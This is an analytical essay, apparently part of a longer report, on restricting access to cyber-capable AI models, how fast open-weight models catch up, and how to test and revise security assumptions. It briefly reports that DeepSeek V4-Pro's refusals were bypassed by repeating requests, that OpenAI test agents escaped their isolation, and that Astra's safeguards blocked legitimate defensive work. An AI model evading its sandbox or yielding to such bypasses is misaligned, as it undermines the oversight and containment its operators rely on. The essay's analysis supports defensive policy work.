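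Project Glasswing, Anthropic's closed group for access to Mythos Preview, had grown to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries by June 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*. The project assumed that Anthropic could keep outsiders out and that other developers wouldn't soon match the model, and both assumptions soon ran into trouble. Outsiders got in through a contractor after guessing the model's web address from Anthropic's naming conventions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives* points out that this result doesn't disprove the risks of Mythos, but it does mean that one company can't keep such abilities scarce for long by restricting access to its own model.

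Open weights have benefits that no hosted service can match. Users can run the model without sending their data to anyone, adapt it, and rely on it without worrying that its developer will change or withdraw it. But the developer can't take the model back once it is released, so the developer's belief about attackers must stay true for as long as copies exist, even after other people have built better tools around the model.

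Companies often combine these options. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now restrict their most cyber-capable configurations to separate access tiers, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

### How much time a restriction buys

A developer that restricts its model can't stop others from building an equally capable one and publishing the weights. In July 2026, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured how long that takes. AISI gave two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. It then looked for earlier closed models with similar scores and counted the months between the releases.

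GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from February. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore estimated that GLM-5.2 lagged closed models by four to seven months. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few cyber ranges. The estimate of four to seven months also doesn't fit DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leaders, so it trailed the best closed models by more than seven months. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and probably underestimated them slightly. Safeguards made little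 difference, because when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, repeating the request was enough to get past the refusal.

Restricting a closed model can delay attackers at most until an equally capable open-weight model appears. AISI calls this lag "preparation time" for defenders. For Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, a lag of four to seven months would end between early August and early November. Organisations take a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws that attackers are known to exploit, so four months leaves time for fewer than three rounds of repair at that pace.

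Restricting access can easily delay attackers by less than the lag suggests. They may steal the weights, get past a partner's controls, or use a rival company's model with weaker safeguards. They can also run a weaker open model many times cheaply. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. State attackers may not have to wait for open weights. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that Chinese developers may well have very good models that they keep private.

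The lag could also turn out longer. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its US counterpart report mixed results for the next leading open model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. On average, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones, about as far as Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

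Writing exploits was harder for Kimi K3. It ran its own code in none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading US models did so in 20 on average. An attacker who needs a complete exploit may therefore have to wait longer than one who wants to move through a weakly defended network.

A developer's own decisions may affect the lag too. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, training one model on another's answers, may help explain the gap. If open-weight developers rely on distillation, restricting a closed model could slow them down and increase the lag. When the lag is measured from release dates, holding back a finished model for three months also makes open models appear three months closer to it, even though they haven't improved.

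The gap in ability between two models depends on how fast models are improving as well as on the lag in months. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a model four months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leading model can, and a model seven months behind about a third as long. If progress speeds up, the same lag will mean a larger gap, and defenders will have to prepare for a bigger change when the open models catch up.

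### The defenders left outside

The case for restricting access is that even a few months' head start can help if the right defenders use it. A browser maker with early access can find and repair flaws, and everyone who installs the update benefits without using the model. A developer that restricts access at first can also widen it later, but it can't reliably narrow access once the weights are public. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, OpenAI calls the present "a defender's window" before advanced attacking abilities become widely available.

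OpenAI had argued earlier, in its April plan, that confining models that can attack to a very small number of partners "misses the central challenge", because attackers already have useful tools and will not wait. National security also depends on local governments, hospitals, schools and water utilities, which are unlikely to be among the first partners. An anonymous open-source security researcher told Axios they feared that restrictions would leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate the next attacks.

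One reply is that a small hospital couldn't run such a model anyway. OpenAI concedes in its plan that many small organisations lack the capacity, and proposes to reach them through security companies and government-supported programmes. If those intermediaries have access, the hospital loses little by not having its own. Independent researchers, small security firms and volunteers who maintain open-source software probably lose most, because they have the skills to use the model but may not have the status to be chosen.

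Defenders also have other tools. Axios reports that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle claims to outperform it in several tests. But this also weakens the case for restricting the model, because if defenders can do without it, many attackers can too, and withholding it achieves less.

A third reply is that the general version of Astra still finds and repairs flaws. That covers much defensive work, but a defender who can't produce an exploit may struggle to show that a flaw is real or urgent. OpenAI admits that Astra's safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, and that they caused more friction at launch than the company ultimately intends.

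The two companies' release practices differ less than their arguments do. In September, OpenAI first gave a small group access to Astra's full cyber abilities, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, and both companies later widened access or planned to. They still differ mainly on how quickly to admit more defenders and how much to offer everyone else in the meantime.

### Two ways to misjudge attackers

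A developer that overrates attackers won't always restrict its model too much. The effect depends on what it overrates.

| Mistake | Likely effect on access |
|---|---|
| Overrating attackers' own skill | Too free, because the model seems to add little |
| Underrating attackers' own skill | Too strict, because the model seems to add a lot |
| Overrating their ability to beat safeguards and vetting | Too strict |
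| Underrating their ability to beat safeguards and vetting | Too free |

The first two effects can reverse when targets are well defended, because an expert may then gain more from the model than a novice.

The harm from giving too much access is easier to see than the harm from giving too little. Victims and investigators may eventually trace an attack to a developer's model, whereas a flaw that an excluded defender would have found stays hidden until an attacker uses it. A developer that wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to restrict access too much, while one that needs revenue will feel pressure to loosen it.

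The probability of danger that justifies restricting a model depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Suppose restricting a harmless model would cost society $1 billion in attacks that defenders could have prevented with it, and releasing a dangerous one would cost $9 billion. Restriction then has the lower expected cost if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 10%. If the developer hosts the model and could withdraw it after $3 billion of damage, the threshold rises to 25%. A developer that puts the chance at 15% should then release the model as a hosted service but keep the weights private.

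The lag changes this calculation too. If an equally dangerous open-weight model is only months away, restriction may delay much of the $9 billion in damage rather than prevent it. If restriction would prevent only $3 billion, the break-even chance is again 25%, even for open weights. But every developer that reasons this way and publishes its weights shortens the lag for the others.

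## How can a guess about attackers be checked and revised?

A developer that releases a model because it estimates a 15% chance of serious misuse would want to know if the true figure were 40%. Sometimes an attack will reveal the mistake. Other mistakes about attackers would go undetected whatever anyone observed, so it helps to know which kind of mistake a threat model contains before deciding how to check it.

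### Claims that no observation can refute

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Cormac Herley (2016) started from the premise that a break-in shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure. A system with a clean record may still have a flaw that nobody has found.

Observation cannot disprove any claim of the form "you must do this to be secure". One example is the claim that a password must have at least 12 characters to be secure. To refute it, a critic would need a shorter password that is secure. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for 15 years without trouble. But a supporter of the rule can reply that somebody will guess it eventually, and because that prediction has no deadline, no number of years without trouble can disprove it.

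One break-in refutes a claim that some measure is enough, but no observation shows that a measure was unnecessary. New attacks can therefore justify adding measures, but no evidence can justify removing old ones. Herley's example is the advice to use a different random password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts, each with a password drawn from about a trillion possibilities (40 bits), would have to memorise 4,000 bits for the passwords and about 525 more to remember which password goes with which account, which is like learning 1,362 digits of pi.

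The same asymmetry affects the assumptions in a threat model. OpenAI assumed that its test agents couldn't escape their isolation, and the Hugging Face breach proved it wrong. An assumption that attackers can do something may never be disproved this way. If experts wrongly believe that a state could read a model's weights from the signals a chip leaks, developers might shield their buildings for decades without anyone discovering the mistake.

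If supporters of a measure claim only that it improves security, their claim is hard to disprove. Suppose companies with the measure suffer as many thefts as companies without it. Supporters can answer that it is a backup, like lifeboats, which make no difference until the ship sinks. They can also say that attackers are using a cheaper route for now, or that the attack is too rare for the comparison to show anything. Herley calculates that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to see an effect. Each answer may be correct, but supporters can use them together to defend a useless measure indefinitely.

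### The attacker nobody has caught

Many people in this field believe that the most capable attackers go undetected. They have some grounds for this, including RAND's report that most of the well-resourced state attacks its national security experts knew of had never become public. But using the belief to defend a particular number makes that number hard to test. Suppose an analyst puts the yearly chance that a state steals a developer's weights at 40%, and five years pass without a known theft. The analyst can say that the thefts went unnoticed, and since a known theft would also have supported the estimate, either outcome fits it.

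The belief also weakens the only test that Herley's argument leaves available. He assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens, and he notes that otherwise no claim about outcomes can be refuted. But a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so someone who says that SL3 defences are enough against every attacker could be wrong for years without knowing it. A record with no known thefts does little to test either side's claim in the argument over SL5.

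An analyst can make the claim testable by committing to a detection rate. Suppose the claim is that states attempt 100 operations a year against AI developers, and the analyst expects defenders to detect each one independently with a probability of 1%. There would then be a 37% chance of a year with no detections, so such a year would be weak evidence against the claim. At a detection rate of 5%, the chance would be only 0.6%, and a year with no detections would nearly refute the claim. The analyst could still defend the claim by lowering the detection rate afterwards, but others would see the change and could ask whether attack exercises support the new rate.

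### Making a claim testable

Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. The claim "A developer needs a limit on outgoing data" states no such conditions, so no test could refute it. A testable version is that an intruder with an administrator's password can copy a terabyte out of this network in a week, unless the developer limits outgoing data. To test this, the developer gives testers the password, a dummy file and a week, once with the limit and once without. If they get the file out both times, or neither time, the result counts against the claim. Starting the testers inside the network also deals with the lifeboat problem, because the test assumes that the outer defences have already failed.

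A guess about attackers has to state definite conditions if it is to be checked. Herley objects to phrases such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker", because anyone who dislikes a result can say that the attacker in the test wasn't motivated enough. "A state-level attacker" has the same problem unless the threat model lists the attacker's assumed staff, time, tools and access.

In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) object to the standard itself. They examined five common complaints that security is not or can't be a science, and argued that many of these rest on an older philosophy of science that later scholars have largely modified or rejected. They would rather ask why the research produces unsatisfactory results. Their argument seems right about science in general, where researchers seldom abandon a theory over one observation, but it doesn't answer Herley's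 practical point. He takes no side on what counts as science, and worries that an organisation that can't discover when a measure is useless will keep paying for it.

A claim that can't be refuted may still be true, and Herley doesn't conclude that measures justified by such claims are worthless. If the claim is wrong, the amount of wasted effort depends on the measure. A secure method for exchanging encryption keys takes a lot of work once and little afterwards, so the waste is small if a simpler method would have done. Rules that slow down every researcher every day waste far more effort if they are unnecessary, so developers should put most of their effort into testing measures of that kind.

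### Four checks compared

| Check | What it can refute | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised attack exercise | The claim that a defence stops a specified attack | Whether real attackers are better than the testers, and whether they will come |
| Forecasts scored against outcomes | A forecaster's claim to give reliable probabilities | Disasters too rare to score, and events nobody detects |
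| Comparison with incident data | "Attackers never do this"; claims about how common something is in recorded attacks | Attacks that nobody noticed or reported |
| Independent review using classified information | Public estimates that conflict with the secret record | Operations hidden from the reviewers' own governments |

In an attack exercise, one success refutes the claim that a defence holds, but it takes many failures to support that claim. RAND's scores depend on whether an attacker's chance of success is above 20%. If equally skilled testers make independent attempts and all fail, it takes 14 failures to rule out a chance of 20% or more with 95% confidence, and 299 to rule out a chance of 1% or more. Testers often don't need advanced techniques. IBM's *2026 X-Force Threat Index* (2026) reports that the company's own testers keep finding poor handling of passwords and badly configured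 software. IBM sells such tests, but the finding fits what CISA reports about intruders. An exercise also records how long the testers went unnoticed, which gives at least a rough upper limit on how often defenders would catch a more skilled attacker.

Forecasts work best for events that are frequent and hard to hide. Suppose one expert gives each developer a 5% yearly chance of losing its weights and another gives 20%. After 14 developer-years without a theft (for example, seven developers watched for two years), the evidence favours the first expert by about 11 to 1. If the experts had said 1% and 3%, it would take 113 developer-years without a theft to favour the lower figure by 10 to 1. Both calculations assume that someone would notice a theft. Forecasters can avoid much of the wait by making dated predictions about earlier steps towards the disaster. AISI's prediction that no model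 released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy range was wrong, but it was a good forecast in this sense because everyone could see the error within the year.

One well-documented incident is enough to refute a claim that attackers can't do something. Incident data are weaker evidence that such a claim is true, for the reason Herley gives. They can also test claims about proportions, such as the share of ransomware attacks that involve AI, but only if investigators agree on what they are counting.

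Reviewers with security clearance can see operations that the public record omits, so they can correct an estimate that is too low. They can also report that the secret record contains no sign of an ability that outsiders have assumed, but the public has to trust them. In June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about AI. According to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, they cited no specific classified sources or methods for their conclusion. The agencies may know more than they published, but an outsider can't tell how much of the warning is based on classified information and how much on public test results.

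A review would be more informative if cleared experts wrote down their own estimate before seeing the developer's, then published only whether the developer's was too low, too high or about right. Writing their estimate first would reduce the influence of the developer's number, and publishing only the comparison would reveal little about sources. The review still wouldn't cover an operation that another state had hidden from the reviewers' agencies.

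### When more evidence is worth buying

Suppose a company spends $30 million a year on a security control that protects against a $1 billion loss. The control pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of that loss by more than 3 percentage points, because 3% of $1 billion is $30 million. Nobody could measure an effect of that size directly, so the company has to rely partly on experts. To tell a yearly risk of 10% from one of 7% with the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 1,350 company-years with the control and as many without it.

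If experts' estimates of the reduction run from 1 to 10 points, some imply that the control wastes money and others that it is a bargain. If they run from 5 to 20 points, every expert would buy it. The second range is wider, at 15 points compared with 9, but the disagreement doesn't affect this decision. A company that commissions more studies whenever estimates vary widely could therefore spend its research budget on the wrong question.

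A company can calculate what further evidence is worth. If the true reduction is equally likely to be 1 point or 10, buying the control loses $20 million a year in the first case and gains $70 million in the second, an average gain of $25 million. A company that could learn the truth beforehand would buy only in the second case and gain $35 million on average. For a one-year decision, perfect information is therefore worth the difference, $10 million.

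Real evidence is imperfect, and its value falls quickly as accuracy drops. An exercise that gives the right answer 90% of the time in either case is worth $5.5 million, and one that does so 80% of the time is worth $1 million. At 70% the exercise is worth nothing, because the control would still have a positive expected gain after a discouraging result, so the company would buy the control anyway. With estimates from 5 to 20 points, even perfect information is worth nothing for this choice.

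The loss needs checking too. If it is $500 million instead of $1 billion, the break-even point rises to 6 points. The estimates of 5 to 20 points then fall on both sides of it, so they no longer show whether the control is worth its cost. An expert may also give inconsistent estimates, such as a 4% risk and a control that cuts that risk by 10 points. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the experts disagreed most about the number of attackers and the damage they do, so estimates that fall on both sides of a break-even point are probably common.

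### How 80% of ransomware became "AI-driven"

A company that wants evidence may look for a published figure. In April 2025, two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of the firm Safe Security released a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). They counted 2,811 ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024 and linked 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to groups "utilizing AI".

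The paper's table shows where the number came from. It lists eight groups whose attacks add up to exactly 2,272. Siegel and colleagues labelled whole groups as AI users and then counted every attack by those groups, whether or not it involved AI. LockBit alone accounts for 815 of the attacks, so reclassifying it would lower the share to 52%.

The labels had little support. For four of the groups, including LockBit, the paper cites advisories from CISA. Gooding (2025) points out in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, a post for the security company Socket, that none of the advisories mention AI and that the paper never defines an "AI-enabled" group. Without those four groups, the share falls to 20%. For another group, Akira, the paper cites a web page whose title is about attacks expected in 2025, after the period studied. The paper also describes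 the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered.

The claim became stronger as people repeated it. The subtitle had already described attacks by groups that use AI as "AI-driven" attacks. The MIT programme's own newsletter, CAMS's *Newsletter #59* (2025), reported that 80% of attacks were "now powered by AI". In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in a trade publication that the statistic "isn't theoretical" (*When Ransomware Meets AI*). Rosenquist (2025) used the claim as a headline, *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*. Readers of any of these would have had to open the original to learn that it classified groups rather than attacks.

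Specialists objected in the autumn. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the groups, called the findings "almost complete nonsense". According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), MIT Sloan removed the paper and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel said the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that someone should find a way to measure it. Gooding notes that Safe Security had a commercial interest in the subject because it sells an AI-based product for measuring cyber risk. She adds that 2025 reports from the EU's cyber security agency and Verizon found no evidence of AI-driven ransomware on the scale claimed.

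The criticism refutes the 80% figure but does not provide a correct one. Beaumont also said he had never seen an AI ransomware incident, but an investigator examining a victim's network may not be able to tell whether AI wrote the malware. He made the remark in 2025, before much of the growth in attackers' use of AI agents.

Figures like this can influence later estimates that appear to be independent evidence. Gooding describes a survey, sponsored by the security company CrowdStrike, in which 38% of security chiefs ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. Such a survey measures what people fear, and some of them may have read that AI powers most attacks. If a researcher then asks the same people for probabilities, the old figure could affect their answers without anyone citing it. Anyone running an expert panel should ask what each estimate is based on and check whether several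 experts are relying on the same report.

### Deciding in advance when to revise

NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published on 22 June, warns that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". The agencies urge leaders to reduce what they expose to the internet, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access controls and rehearse for incidents. They acknowledge that none of this advice is new.

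The warning is more useful as a reason to give every assumption an expiry date than as a prediction, because it doesn't specify which assumptions will fail or what would show that they had lasted longer than expected. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that AI can complete grows about 2.4-fold in six months and almost sixfold in a year, so an annual review seems too infrequent for any assumption about what AI can do.

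Some changes shouldn't wait for the next review. A developer can turn the agencies' advice, and the events of 2026, into triggers like these.

| Assumption | Event that should reopen it |
|---|---|
| The company fixes urgent flaws before attackers use them | Attackers exploit a flaw in software it runs sooner after disclosure than its own median repair time |
| The machines that hold the weights are isolated | A tester or an AI agent reaches one from a network that should have no route to it |
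| An old system is safe enough for now | Its maker stops issuing fixes |
| Partners control who uses a restricted model | A partner can't say who is behind an active account |
| Staff would contain an intruder within a day | Testers go unnoticed for longer than that |
| Amateurs can't complete a whole attack | An AI agent does so for under $1,000, with prompts from someone untrained |
| Attackers have nothing as good as the restricted model | An open-weight model matches it on the tests that justified the restriction |

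The trigger for amateurs had arguably been met by June 2026, when RAND published its follow-up study of AI agents. Developers of restricted models should also run older models on the same tests at the start. The US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 after Amazon reported on what it could do, but CyberScoop reports that older Claude models and open-source Chinese models could already do the same things.

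A trigger should start a review assigned to a named person with a deadline, because people can easily dismiss a warning that nobody has to act on, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June. It shouldn't change the defences automatically, because a company with many triggers will have some false alarms.

All of these triggers call for more caution, so a company that used only them would keep adding measures and never drop any, as Herley describes. It also needs conditions for dropping a measure, preferably written when it adopts the measure, before anyone has a budget to defend. For the $30 million control, the company might run a yearly exercise in which testers start inside the outer defences and make 20 attempts with the control on and 20 with it off. That is too few attempts to detect a small benefit, but if the control's supporters expect it to cut the testers' success rate from 60% to 10%, an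 effect that large would very probably show up. If it doesn't, they should have to give a new reason for keeping the control.
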